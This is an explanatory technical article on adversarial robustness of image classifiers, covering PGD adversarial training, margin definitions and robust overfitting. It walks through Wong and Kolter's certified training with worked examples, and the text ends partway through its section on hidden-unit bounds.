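# Adversarial margin maximisation and overfitting: the Wong and Kolter approach to robust training

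## Adversarial examples and worst-case training

Worst-case training teaches a neural network to classify inputs correctly even after someone has altered them slightly to cause a mistake. The network learns from the most damaging version of each training example, within a small fixed limit on the change, instead of from the example itself. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, devised one of the earliest versions with a mathematical guarantee in 2017 and 2018. In 2020, they and their colleague Leslie Rice reported that the more common version, which has no guarantee, overfits. Past a certain point, further training makes the network worse at resisting attacks on images it has not seen. Ordinary deep learning seldom overfits this way, so training on worst cases may be the cause.

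### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds constants, replaces every negative result with zero, and repeats this over several layers. The replacement step, $\max(0, z)$, is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

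Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the logits are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one and takes minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. A probability of 0.99 on the true class gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. An optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each weight to increase the loss, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

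An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the normal way, and it classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, it classified 3.5% correctly.

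The limit on a change depends on how one measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change that training or testing allows, measured in the chosen norm. Researchers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 then lets an attacker move every colour value up or down by up to eight steps out of 255, about 3% of the range.

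The limit on an attacker depends on the norm as much as on the radius. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 128/255 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, however, the attacker may shift a single colour value by 128 steps, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, if the other values stay the same. The set of changes an attacker may make is called the threat model, and a claim of robustness means little without one. Both norms also leave out some changes that would not mislead a person. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives the examples of simple image rotations and specially made glasses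 that fooled face-recognition software.

### The min-max objective

Normal training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the sum of the losses $\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$ over the training examples, where $f_\theta(x_i)$ stands for the logits on image $x_i$ and $y_i$ for its true class. Worst-case training replaces each loss by the highest loss near the example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

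The attacker solves the inner maximisation by choosing the change $\delta$, while whoever trains the network solves the outer minimisation by choosing the weights. As the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses, the attacker moves second and knows the weights, because the maximum is inside the minimum. A defence that works only while its details are secret therefore doesn't count as robust under this objective.

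The formula is attractive because a small value guarantees robustness. If the inner maximum for an image is below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the true class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere within the radius, so no permitted change can alter the prediction. Mądry and colleagues noted that objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and they added evidence that such objectives could be used with some success on deep networks.

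### Projected gradient descent

Their tool for the inner problem was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and stays within the perturbation radius. The calculation that gives the gradient with respect to the weights also gives it with respect to the input, so an attacker can find out, for each colour value, whether raising it raises or lowers the loss. From a random starting change inside the radius, one ℓ∞ step of size $\alpha$ is

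$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. The projection then clips any value that has overshot back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose a colour value that was originally 100 has already been changed by +7, and its gradient is positive. The step takes the change to +9, the projection cuts it back to +8, and the attacked image has 108 at that spot. If the gradient is negative at the next step, the change falls to +6. With an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed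 length, and the projection shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds the limit.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the unchanged image. It needs much less computation but produces weaker adversarial examples.

Training runs PGD on each batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked images, and updates the weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum lies. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because ReLUs have a kink at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, and relied on the observation that the loss on attacked training images kept falling anyway. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that training with $N$ attack steps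 is typically $N$ times slower than normal.

### Why the inner maximum is out of reach

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but there are many, and the ReLUs make it hard to find the highest one with certainty. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the logits depend linearly on the input, and a linear program can check whether another class can overtake the true one. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ such patterns. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this splitting into cases and how quickly it becomes a bottleneck. Its networks, built to issue advisories on board aircraft, have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns before any shortcuts.

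*Reluplex* (2017), an exact verification algorithm, delays splitting ReLUs and often avoids most of the splits. The same work shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, may still have to split some ReLUs to guarantee that it finishes. Training would need the exact answer for every image on every pass through the data, which for CIFAR-10 means solving 50,000 such problems per pass.

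### Bounds from below and from above

What one can compute is a number on either side of the maximum:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{attack}}),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;\le\; U_\epsilon(x, y)$$

Any attack gives a lower bound on the maximum loss, because the change it finds is one of the permitted changes. A relaxation gives an upper bound $U_\epsilon$. It replaces the set of logits that permitted inputs can produce with a larger set that contains it and is easy to search. The highest loss over this larger set is at least the true maximum.

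Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the true maximum may stay high at a point the attack missed. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound, such as the one behind Wong and Kolter's certificate. A low upper bound guarantees that the true maximum is also low, but minimising it may penalise a network for attacks that cannot happen.

How much PGD misses is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and found the final losses tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. But in the same paper, PGD with an ℓ2 limit found almost no adversarial examples against an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness, even at large radii, probably because the network had learned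 to mask its gradients. An attack that did not use gradients showed the network to be much more fragile.

The two bounds also apply to error rates. Clean error is the error rate on unchanged test inputs. Robust error is the error rate on test inputs under a stated attack. Certified error is a proven upper bound on the error rate under any attack in the threat model, and it counts every test input for which the proof fails. (Wong and Kolter's papers call this last quantity "robust error".) On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, their certified network had a clean error of 1.80%, a robust error under PGD of 4.11% and a certified error of 5.82%. The true worst-case error therefore lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. For 171 of the 10,000 test digits, PGD found no successful attack but the proof could not rule one out. A normally trained network had a clean error of 1.07% and a robust error of 81.68%.

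### Overfitting in the ordinary sense

All of these rates can differ between the images a network trained on and new ones. The difference between training error and test error is the generalisation gap. A model overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it matches the training data so closely that it fits chance patterns in the sample and does worse on new data as a result. According to classical statistics, any model flexible enough to fit all its training data should overfit, and test error should first fall and then rise as flexibility grows.

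Large networks mostly do not behave like that. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. It still classified between 86% and 89% of test images correctly, depending on which standard precautions against overfitting they used. When they gave the training images random labels, the same network learned those perfectly too, with test accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing. So the good result on real labels does not come from an inability to memorise. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, which for CIFAR-10 comes to about 103,000 weights.

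A gap of 11 to 14 percentage points is not small, and one could call it overfitting. Even so, training until the training error reaches zero does little harm, since test error usually keeps falling or levels off. However, Zhang and colleagues found that stopping early could help when other precautions were absent.

It is unsettled why fitting the training data perfectly does so little harm. Many sets of weights achieve a perfect fit, and the optimiser has to end up at one of them. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that the standard optimiser finds the fit with the smallest weights, which suggests a built-in bias towards simple solutions. Others have found double descent, in which test error rises with model size, as the classical account predicts, then falls again once the model is well past the size needed for a perfect fit. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg,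 Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that such accounts are incomplete, because no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good performance on new data. That is a fair complaint. If nobody can say exactly why normal training avoids overfitting, it is hard to predict which of the changes made for robust training would cause it.

### From 2017 to 2020

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images attacked with FGSM, but attacks with more steps still fooled those networks. Mądry and colleagues introduced PGD training in June 2017. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, a result they considered far from satisfactory.

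Wong and Kolter posted their certified method in November 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Many of the defences proposed in those years had failed against stronger attacks within months, and a proof offered a way to avoid this. Later in 2018 they published a second paper, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, with Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen. Wong's doctoral thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (2020), describes how random projections, which estimate the bound with little computation, extended the method to medium-sized convolutional networks.

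In January 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that adversarial training with a single-step attack could match PGD training if the attack began from a random point. This method sometimes fails when robustness to strong attacks suddenly collapses, which they called catastrophic overfitting. In February, the same team, with Rice as first author, described robust overfitting, in which adversarial training keeps reducing the worst-case loss on training data while robust error on test data rises. They distinguished it from catastrophic overfitting because it also occurs when the training attack is strong.

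## What an adversarial margin is

A robust error rate measures how often an attack succeeds, but not how close the failed attempts came to succeeding. A margin provides this information by measuring how safely a classifier gets an input right. Researchers use the word for several quantities, some of which are differences between scores and others distances in the input space. An argument that holds for one kind can fail for the other.

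### Logit, worst-case, distance and certified margins

Let $f_j(x)$ be the logit of class $j$ on input $x$, and $y$ the true class. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

$$m(x,y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

If a picture of a cat gets 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and less for everything else, its logit margin is 1.5. A negative value means a wrong prediction. The worst-case margin is the smallest logit margin anywhere within the perturbation radius:

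$$m_\epsilon(x,y) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} m(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The distance margin is the length of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, where a tie between two classes counts as wrong:

$$d(x,y) = \min\,\{\, \|\delta\| : m(x+\delta,\,y) \le 0 \,\}$$

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition in a method that directly maximises the distance margin of deep networks. A certified margin is any proven lower bound on the worst-case margin. If it is positive, no attack within the radius can succeed, but the true worst-case margin may still be positive when the certified margin is negative.

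The worst-case margin at radius $\epsilon$ is positive exactly when the distance margin $d$ exceeds $\epsilon$. Suppose first that $d > \epsilon$. Then no change of length $\epsilon$ or less causes a mistake, so the logit margin is positive at every point the attacker can reach. Because the logits vary continuously and the attacker's region includes its boundary, the logit margin reaches its minimum at one of these points, so the worst-case margin is positive. Now suppose that the worst-case margin is positive. Then every mistake lies outside the region. Because ties count as mistakes, there is a nearest mistake, and its distance $d$ is greater than $\epsilon$.

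As $\epsilon$ grows from zero, the worst-case margin starts at the logit margin, never rises, and first reaches zero when $\epsilon$ equals the distance margin $d$. The worst-case margin is therefore positive exactly when $\epsilon < d$, but two inputs with the same worst-case margin at one radius can have very different distance margins.

### Separation in the data

All four margins depend on the classifier, but the separation between classes is fixed before training starts. This separation is the distance between the nearest examples with different labels, and it limits what training can achieve. If two examples with different labels lie a distance $s$ apart, their distance margins cannot add up to more than $s$, because otherwise the classifier would have to assign some point between them to both classes.

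In a small example, Wong and Kolter scattered 12 points in a unit square, at least 0.16 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and labelled them at random. Squares that extend 0.08 in every direction from the points do not overlap, so a classifier can in principle be right everywhere inside them. Normal training still produced a boundary that cut through some of the squares, while certified training produced one that provably avoids them all. Because the random labels had no pattern to learn, the example shows that a classifier can have large margins on its training data without being able to predict new labels.

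### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, one can compute the margins exactly. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, let the score be $w \cdot x + b$, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score. The logit margin is then $y(w \cdot x + b)$. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit does the most damage by moving every input value by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which costs $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights:

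$$m_\epsilon = y(w \cdot x + b) - \epsilon \|w\|_1, \qquad d = \frac{y(w \cdot x + b)}{\|w\|_1}$$

The second formula applies to correctly classified inputs. For example, with $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$, $x = (1, 0.5)$ and label +1, the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the attacker lowers the first value to 0.8 and raises the second to 0.7, so the worst-case score is $1.5 - 0.2 \cdot 3 = 0.9$. The distance margin is $1.5/3 = 0.5$, and the score is zero at the point (0.5, 1). With an ℓ2 limit, the Euclidean length of $w$, about 2.24, replaces the sum of absolute values, and the distance becomes 0.67. The norm of $w$ that corresponds to a given limit on the attacker is called the dual norm, written $\|w\|_*$.

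Doubling $w$ doubles the score to 3 and the worst-case score to 1.8, but the boundary stays where it was and the distance is still 0.5. A large logit margin alone therefore doesn't show that an input is robust. With the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the worst-case loss falls from 0.34 to 0.15 although no input has become more robust. At a radius of 0.6, which exceeds the distance margin, the worst-case score is −0.3, and doubling the weights raises the loss from 0.85 to 1.04. Scaling up the weights reduces the worst-case loss on inputs that are already robust and increases it on those that are not.

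A deep network has no single weight vector, but a similar formula gives a lower bound on its distance margin. If the gap between the true logit and each other logit changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance near the input, the distance margin is at least $m/L$, as long as the nearest misclassified point lies within the region where that limit holds. Training can raise $m$ and $L$ by the same factor, which leaves the bound unchanged.

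### What Wong and Kolter's method maximises

Wong and Kolter do not call their 2018 method margin maximisation, but the name fits, because their certificate is a lower bound on a margin. For each wrong class $j$ they compute a number $J_j$ that is no greater than the smallest value of $f_y - f_j$ within the radius. The smallest of these numbers is a certified margin. With cross-entropy, the training loss for one example is

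$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-J_j}\Big)$$

Raising any $J_j$ lowers this loss. As before, a loss below $\log 2$ guarantees robustness, so the distance margin is greater than $\epsilon$. The method thus raises a lower bound on the worst-case margin at a single radius chosen in advance. The loss does not measure distance beyond that radius.

Wong and Kolter also computed a certified distance for each MNIST test digit, which is the largest radius at which the proof still worked. This took five or six steps of Newton's method. On a normally trained network, the certified distance for correctly classified digits was around 0.007. After certified training with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it was about 0.1, as they expected from the training radius.

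The true distances may have grown less than fourteenfold, because the certificate is much looser on a normally trained network and 0.007 may be far too low. But some of the gain is certainly real. PGD at radius 0.1 fooled the normal network on about four digits in five, so those digits had distance margins of at most 0.1.

### Why researchers expected margins to prevent overfitting

The hope that large margins prevent overfitting is older than deep learning. It comes from the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that, when a straight boundary can separate the classes, picks the one farthest from the nearest training example. If one scales $w$ so that this example has a score of 1, its distance is $1/\|w\|_*$, and maximising the margin amounts to minimising the norm of the weights. According to statistical learning theory, small weights restrict how complicated the classifier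 can be, and this limits the generalisation gap. (On some data, the maximum-margin classifier generalises badly all the same.)

When no straight boundary separates the classes, the SVM minimises a sum of hinge losses plus a penalty on the norm. The hinge loss, $[1 - y(w \cdot x + b)]_+$, is zero for scores of at least 1 on the correct side and rises in a straight line below that. The plus sign means that negative values become zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is a form of robustness:

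$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_i \big[1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) + b)\big]_+ \;=\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \big[1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big]_+$$

On the left, an attacker has a total budget $c$ to spread over the whole training set. On the right is the ordinary SVM with a norm penalty. (The usual version squares the norm, which only changes the appropriate strength of the penalty.)

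If the data are not separable, every choice of $w$ and $b$ misclassifies at least one example. That example's loss is on the sloping part of the hinge, so an attacker who uses the whole budget on it raises the total loss by exactly $c\|w\|_*$. Spreading the budget over several examples gains no more. If the data are separable, the attacker may have to use some of the budget to move an example across the flat part, in which case the right-hand side is only an upper bound. The equality therefore requires a classifier that is linear (in the inputs or in a fixed set of features computed from them), the hinge loss, data that are not separable, and a single budget shared by all examples.

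Worst-case training gives each example its own budget $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the objective becomes

$$\sum_i \big[1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) + \epsilon \|w\|_*\big]_+$$

The penalty is now inside the loss. In the example above, with a score of 1.5 and an ℓ1 norm of 3, a radius of 0.1 gives $1 - 1.5 + 0.3 = -0.2$, so the loss is zero and the example contributes no penalty. The penalty applies in full to a poorly classified example. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic because they let the attacker disturb every example at once, so the total penalty can grow with the number of examples. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove the same formula for any loss that falls as the score on the correct side rises. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss with $\epsilon\|w\|_*$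 subtracted from the margin.

The SVM's penalty grows with the weights however well the classifier fits the data, so it always discourages large weights. Worst-case training puts the penalty inside the loss, where it can stop having this effect. Once every training example has a positive worst-case margin, multiplying $w$ by a large number drives the worst-case logistic loss towards zero, even with the penalty included. We therefore cannot assume that worst-case training controls overfitting just because the SVM does.

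Xu and colleagues argued that SVMs generalise because they are robust. They treated test examples as slightly disturbed copies of training examples, and proved that, as the training set grows, almost every test example has a training example with the same label within a distance $c$. The norm penalty then accounts for the difference between the two. If this explanation is right, worst-case training should reduce overfitting.

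But the theorem is little help with images. Its proof divides the input space into cells with sides of length $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1, and a generous $c$ of 1, this gives more than $10^{5000}$ cells, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless there are more training examples than cells. Real images surely occupy very few of these cells, but the proof does not use this because it has to hold for any distribution of data.

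### How quickly adversarial training reaches a margin

On separable data, even normal training eventually produces a large margin. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns a linear classifier towards the SVM solution. Charles and colleagues asked how long this takes, and whether adversarial training is faster. They used ℓ2 distances and assumed that the attack radius $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the largest possible distance between a separating linear boundary and the nearest training example.

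They show how slow normal training can be with a single training point, (1, 0) with label +1, for which $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the weights start at (0, 10) and the target distance margin is 0.5. Every gradient points along the first coordinate, so the second weight stays at 10 and the first has to grow to about 5.8. As it grows, the loss flattens and the steps shrink. With a step size of 1, training takes a little over 300 steps. Training from (0, 20) takes more than 100,000, because the number of steps grows exponentially with the initial size of the second weight.

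Adversarial training with a radius of 0.5 moves the training point against the current weights before each update. When the weights start at (0, 10), the first attack moves the point to (1, −0.5), so the update raises the first weight and lowers the second. After six steps of the same size, the distance margin is above 0.5.

The general bound is simplest for the perceptron, an old learning rule that changes the weights only when it meets a mistake. In the adversarial version, a mistake is any example with a worst-case margin of zero or less. If the weights start at zero and no example is longer than 1, Charles and colleagues prove that the rule makes at most

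$$\left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{\gamma-\epsilon}\right)^2$$

updates before every training example has a distance margin of at least $\epsilon$. Each update moves the weights at least $\gamma - \epsilon$ in the direction of the best separator, while after $T$ updates their total length is at most $(1+\epsilon)\sqrt{T}$. Progress along one direction cannot exceed the total length, so $T$ cannot be large. With $\gamma = 1$, the limit is 9 updates at a radius of 0.5 and 361 at a radius of 0.9. For logistic regression with gradient descent, the number of steps is likewise bounded by a power of $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)$, given a small enough step size.

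Adversarial examples alone do not produce this speed. Charles and colleagues considered a learner that, in each round, picks any boundary that correctly separates the original data and all the adversarial examples so far. In the worst case, this learner can keep choosing boundaries with small margins for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of input values. This is because there are exponentially many widely spaced directions in which a boundary can be bad, and ruling out one leaves the others available.

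In experiments on synthetic points and on two species from the classic iris dataset, adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to its perturbation radius, then increased the margin slowly. This pattern looks much like the one in Wong and Kolter's certified distances. The theory covers linear classifiers and margins on the training data, and gives no bound on test error.

### The minimum and the average

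So far, a large margin on a dataset has meant a large minimum margin, which is the margin of the example nearest the boundary. The minimum can be a poor guide to the margins of the other examples. Suppose a dataset has nine examples at (3, 0) and one at (0.5, 1), all with label +1, and the boundary must be a straight line through the origin. With weights (1, 0), the ℓ2 distance margin is 3 for each of the nine and 0.5 for the last one. Weights (1, 2) give the largest possible minimum, 1.12, but they reduce the margin of each of the nine to 1.34 and the average from 2.75 to 1.32. An attacker with a radius of 1 can fool the classifier with weights (1, 0) on one example and the classifier with weights (1, 2) on none. With a radius of 2, the attacker can still fool the first on only one example but can fool the second on all ten.

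Wu and Yu, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), report that normal training has a similar effect on real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. The minimum margin rose towards that of the SVM, as Soudry's theorem predicts, while the average margin fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and then kept falling. They saw the same pattern in six more models, three on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks. They suggest that normal training improves accuracy on the hardest examples by moving the boundary closer to most of the others. They do not claim that the minimum and average margins must always conflict, and the two need not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset.

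The distances are exact for the linear two-digit classifier, but Wu and Yu had to estimate them for the networks. For 500 images from each training and test set, they divided the gap between logits by the steepest gradient among 51,200 random points around the image. The estimate is too high when the random points miss the steepest place, but the division itself tends to make it too low. The trend during training is therefore more trustworthy than any single value.

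Their further claim, that the average margin is the better indicator of robustness, has mixed support. In a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, three training methods gave average margins of 0.17, 0.45 and 0.54, and accuracies of 10%, 33% and 36% under an ℓ2 PGD attack of radius 0.4. But on MNIST, a normally trained convolutional network with an average margin of 1.01 kept 87.5% accuracy at radius 2, while one trained to limit how fast its outputs change had an average margin of 1.34 and kept 27%. The normal network's accuracy hardly fell between radius 1 and radius 2, which suggests that PGD missed adversarial examples. If so, the 87.5% figure overstates that network's robustness, and the comparison is not evidence for or against the average margin.

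## Wong and Kolter's certified training, step by step

Wong and Kolter's certified margin has to be quick to compute, because training recomputes it for every image at every step. They first replace the set of outputs that an attacker can produce with a larger set that a linear program can search. They then replace the linear program with a much faster calculation that never gives a higher value, and train the network to make that value large.

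### The set of reachable outputs

Let $z_1$ be the input $x$. Each layer computes $\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i$ and, except for the last one, applies the ReLU, $z_{i+1} = \max(0, \hat z_{i+1})$. The final vector $\hat z_k$ contains the logits. Wong and Kolter call the set of all logits that an attacker can produce the adversarial polytope:

$$\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon(x) = \{\, f_\theta(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}$$

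Checking whether class $j$ can overtake the true class $y$ requires finding the smallest value of $f_y - f_j$ in the adversarial polytope. This set is generally not convex, so the point halfway between two reachable outputs may be unreachable, and a search can get stuck at a minimum that is not the lowest one. Wong and Kolter therefore use a relaxation, searching a larger, convex set that contains the polytope.

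A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Let

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.3$$

where $m$ is the logit margin. At $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ the hidden units output 0.7 and 0.3, so the margin is 0.7. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, an attacker can choose any $x_1$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and any $x_2$ from −0.1 to 0.5. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ never falls below 0.1, so the first unit is always active. When $x_1 \ge x_2$, the margin simplifies to $2x_2 + 0.3$, which is lowest at $x_2 = -0.1$, where it equals 0.10. When $x_1 < x_2$, the second unit outputs zero and the margin stays above 0.7. The true worst-case margin is therefore 0.10, and no attack within the radius succeeds.

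### The triangle relaxation

Suppose we know that the input to a ReLU stays between a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$, whatever permitted change the attacker makes. If $\ell \ge 0$, the unit is always active and its output equals its input. If $u \le 0$, the output is always zero. In both cases the unit is linear, so it causes no difficulty.

The difficulty comes from units whose input may change sign. On a graph of output against input, such a ReLU follows a bent line from $(\ell, 0)$ through the origin to $(u, u)$. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the triangle that has these three points as its corners:

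$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u - \ell}$$

Any point in the triangle counts as a possible pair of input and output. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. PLANET, an exact verifier, had already used the same relaxation, but only as one step in a longer search that also split ReLUs into cases.

In the small network, the input to the second unit ranges from −0.3 to 0.9. The upper edge of its triangle is the line $0.75(\hat z + 0.3)$. At an input of zero, the real unit outputs zero, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.225.

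### The linear program

The conditions on the network and the limits on the attacker are now all linear equations or inequalities. Minimising $f_y - f_j$ under them is therefore a linear program, which reliable algorithms can solve. If the minimum is positive for every wrong class $j$, no attack within the radius can succeed.

The margin of the small network falls as $h_2$ rises, so the minimum lies on the upper edge of the triangle. Substituting $h_2 = 0.75(x_1 - x_2 + 0.3)$ gives a margin of $0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 + 0.075$, which reaches its minimum of −0.05 at $(0.2, -0.1)$. The triangle allows $h_2 = 0.45$ at that point, but the real network has $h_2 = 0.3$ and a margin of 0.10. Because the minimum is negative, the linear program fails to certify the input, even though it is robust.

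A cruder method, interval arithmetic, keeps only the range of each unit. The first unit outputs at least 0.1 and the second at most 0.9, so the margin is at least $0.1 - 0.9 + 0.3 = -0.50$. But the first unit reaches its minimum only at $x_1 = 0.2$ and the second reaches its maximum only at $x_1 = 0.8$, so no single input produces both. The linear program gives a better bound because it requires both hidden units to share the same input.

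Solving linear programs is still far too slow for training. The network that Wong and Kolter trained on MNIST has 4,804 hidden units, and each image needs a separate program for each of the nine wrong classes. One pass through the 60,000 training images would require solving 540,000 programs with thousands of variables each.

### The dual as a backward pass

Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a second problem that maximises something else. Any permitted choice of the dual's variables gives a value no higher than the original program's minimum. We can therefore get a valid lower bound on the margin without solving the dual, by making a reasonable guess that satisfies its constraints.

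Theorem 1 in the paper shows how to make such guesses by running a modified copy of the network backwards. Let $c$ be the vector with +1 for class $y$, −1 for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $c^\top \hat z_k$ is the difference between the two logits. The backward pass starts with $\nu_k = -c$ and computes $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$ at each layer. It then changes each entry according to the bounds on the corresponding ReLU:

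$$\nu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \le 0 \\ \hat\nu & \text{if } \ell \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{u}{u-\ell}\,[\hat\nu]_+ - \alpha\,[\hat\nu]_- & \text{if } \ell < 0 < u \end{cases}$$

Here $[\hat\nu]_+$ and $[\hat\nu]_-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of $\hat\nu$, and $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1, chosen separately for each unit. According to the theorem, the dual of the linear program consists of choosing the values of $\alpha$ that maximise

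$$J_\epsilon = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \epsilon\,\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1} \sum_{\text{uncertain units}} \ell\,[\nu]_+$$

Wong and Kolter skip the maximisation and set every $\alpha$ to $u/(u-\ell)$. The backward pass then differs from the usual gradient calculation only at ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. There, the dual network multiplies the gradient by the slope $u/(u-\ell)$, which lies between 0 and 1, instead of by 1 if the ReLU is active on the given input and 0 if it is not.

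The first two terms are the value at $x$ of a linear function that approximates the margin. The third is the most that an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can lower this function, as in the linear classifier of the previous section. The last term accounts for the extra room in the triangles. It is never positive, because $\ell$ is negative for uncertain units.

For the small network, the backward pass starts at −1 and reaches the hidden units as $(-1, 1)$. The first unit is always active and leaves its entry unchanged, while the second multiplies its entry by 0.75. The weights of the first layer turn $(-1, 0.75)$ into $\hat\nu_1 = (-0.25, -1.75)$. The four terms are 0.3, 0.475, −0.6 and −0.225, which add up to −0.05. This sum equals the minimum of the linear program, because the only uncertain unit lowers the margin and $\alpha$ has no effect on it.

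When an uncertain unit raises the margin, the fixed choice of $\alpha$ can make the bound looser. It effectively replaces the triangle with a strip between two parallel lines, one along the triangle's upper edge and one through the origin. For an input between −0.3 and 0.9, the strip allows an output as low as −0.225, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Setting $\alpha$ to zero would give the correct minimum of zero. But the fixed choice makes the whole backward pass linear, which lets the method bound many units at once. Wong notes in his thesis that later researchers obtained the same bound by carrying linear functions forwards through the network.

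### Bounds on the hidden units

All of this depends on knowing $\ell$ and $u$ for every ReLU. They are easy to find in the first hidden layer, because the inputs to the ReLUs are linear functions of $x$. Each of these inputs changes by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which is why the second unit above has a range of $0.3 \pm 0.6$.

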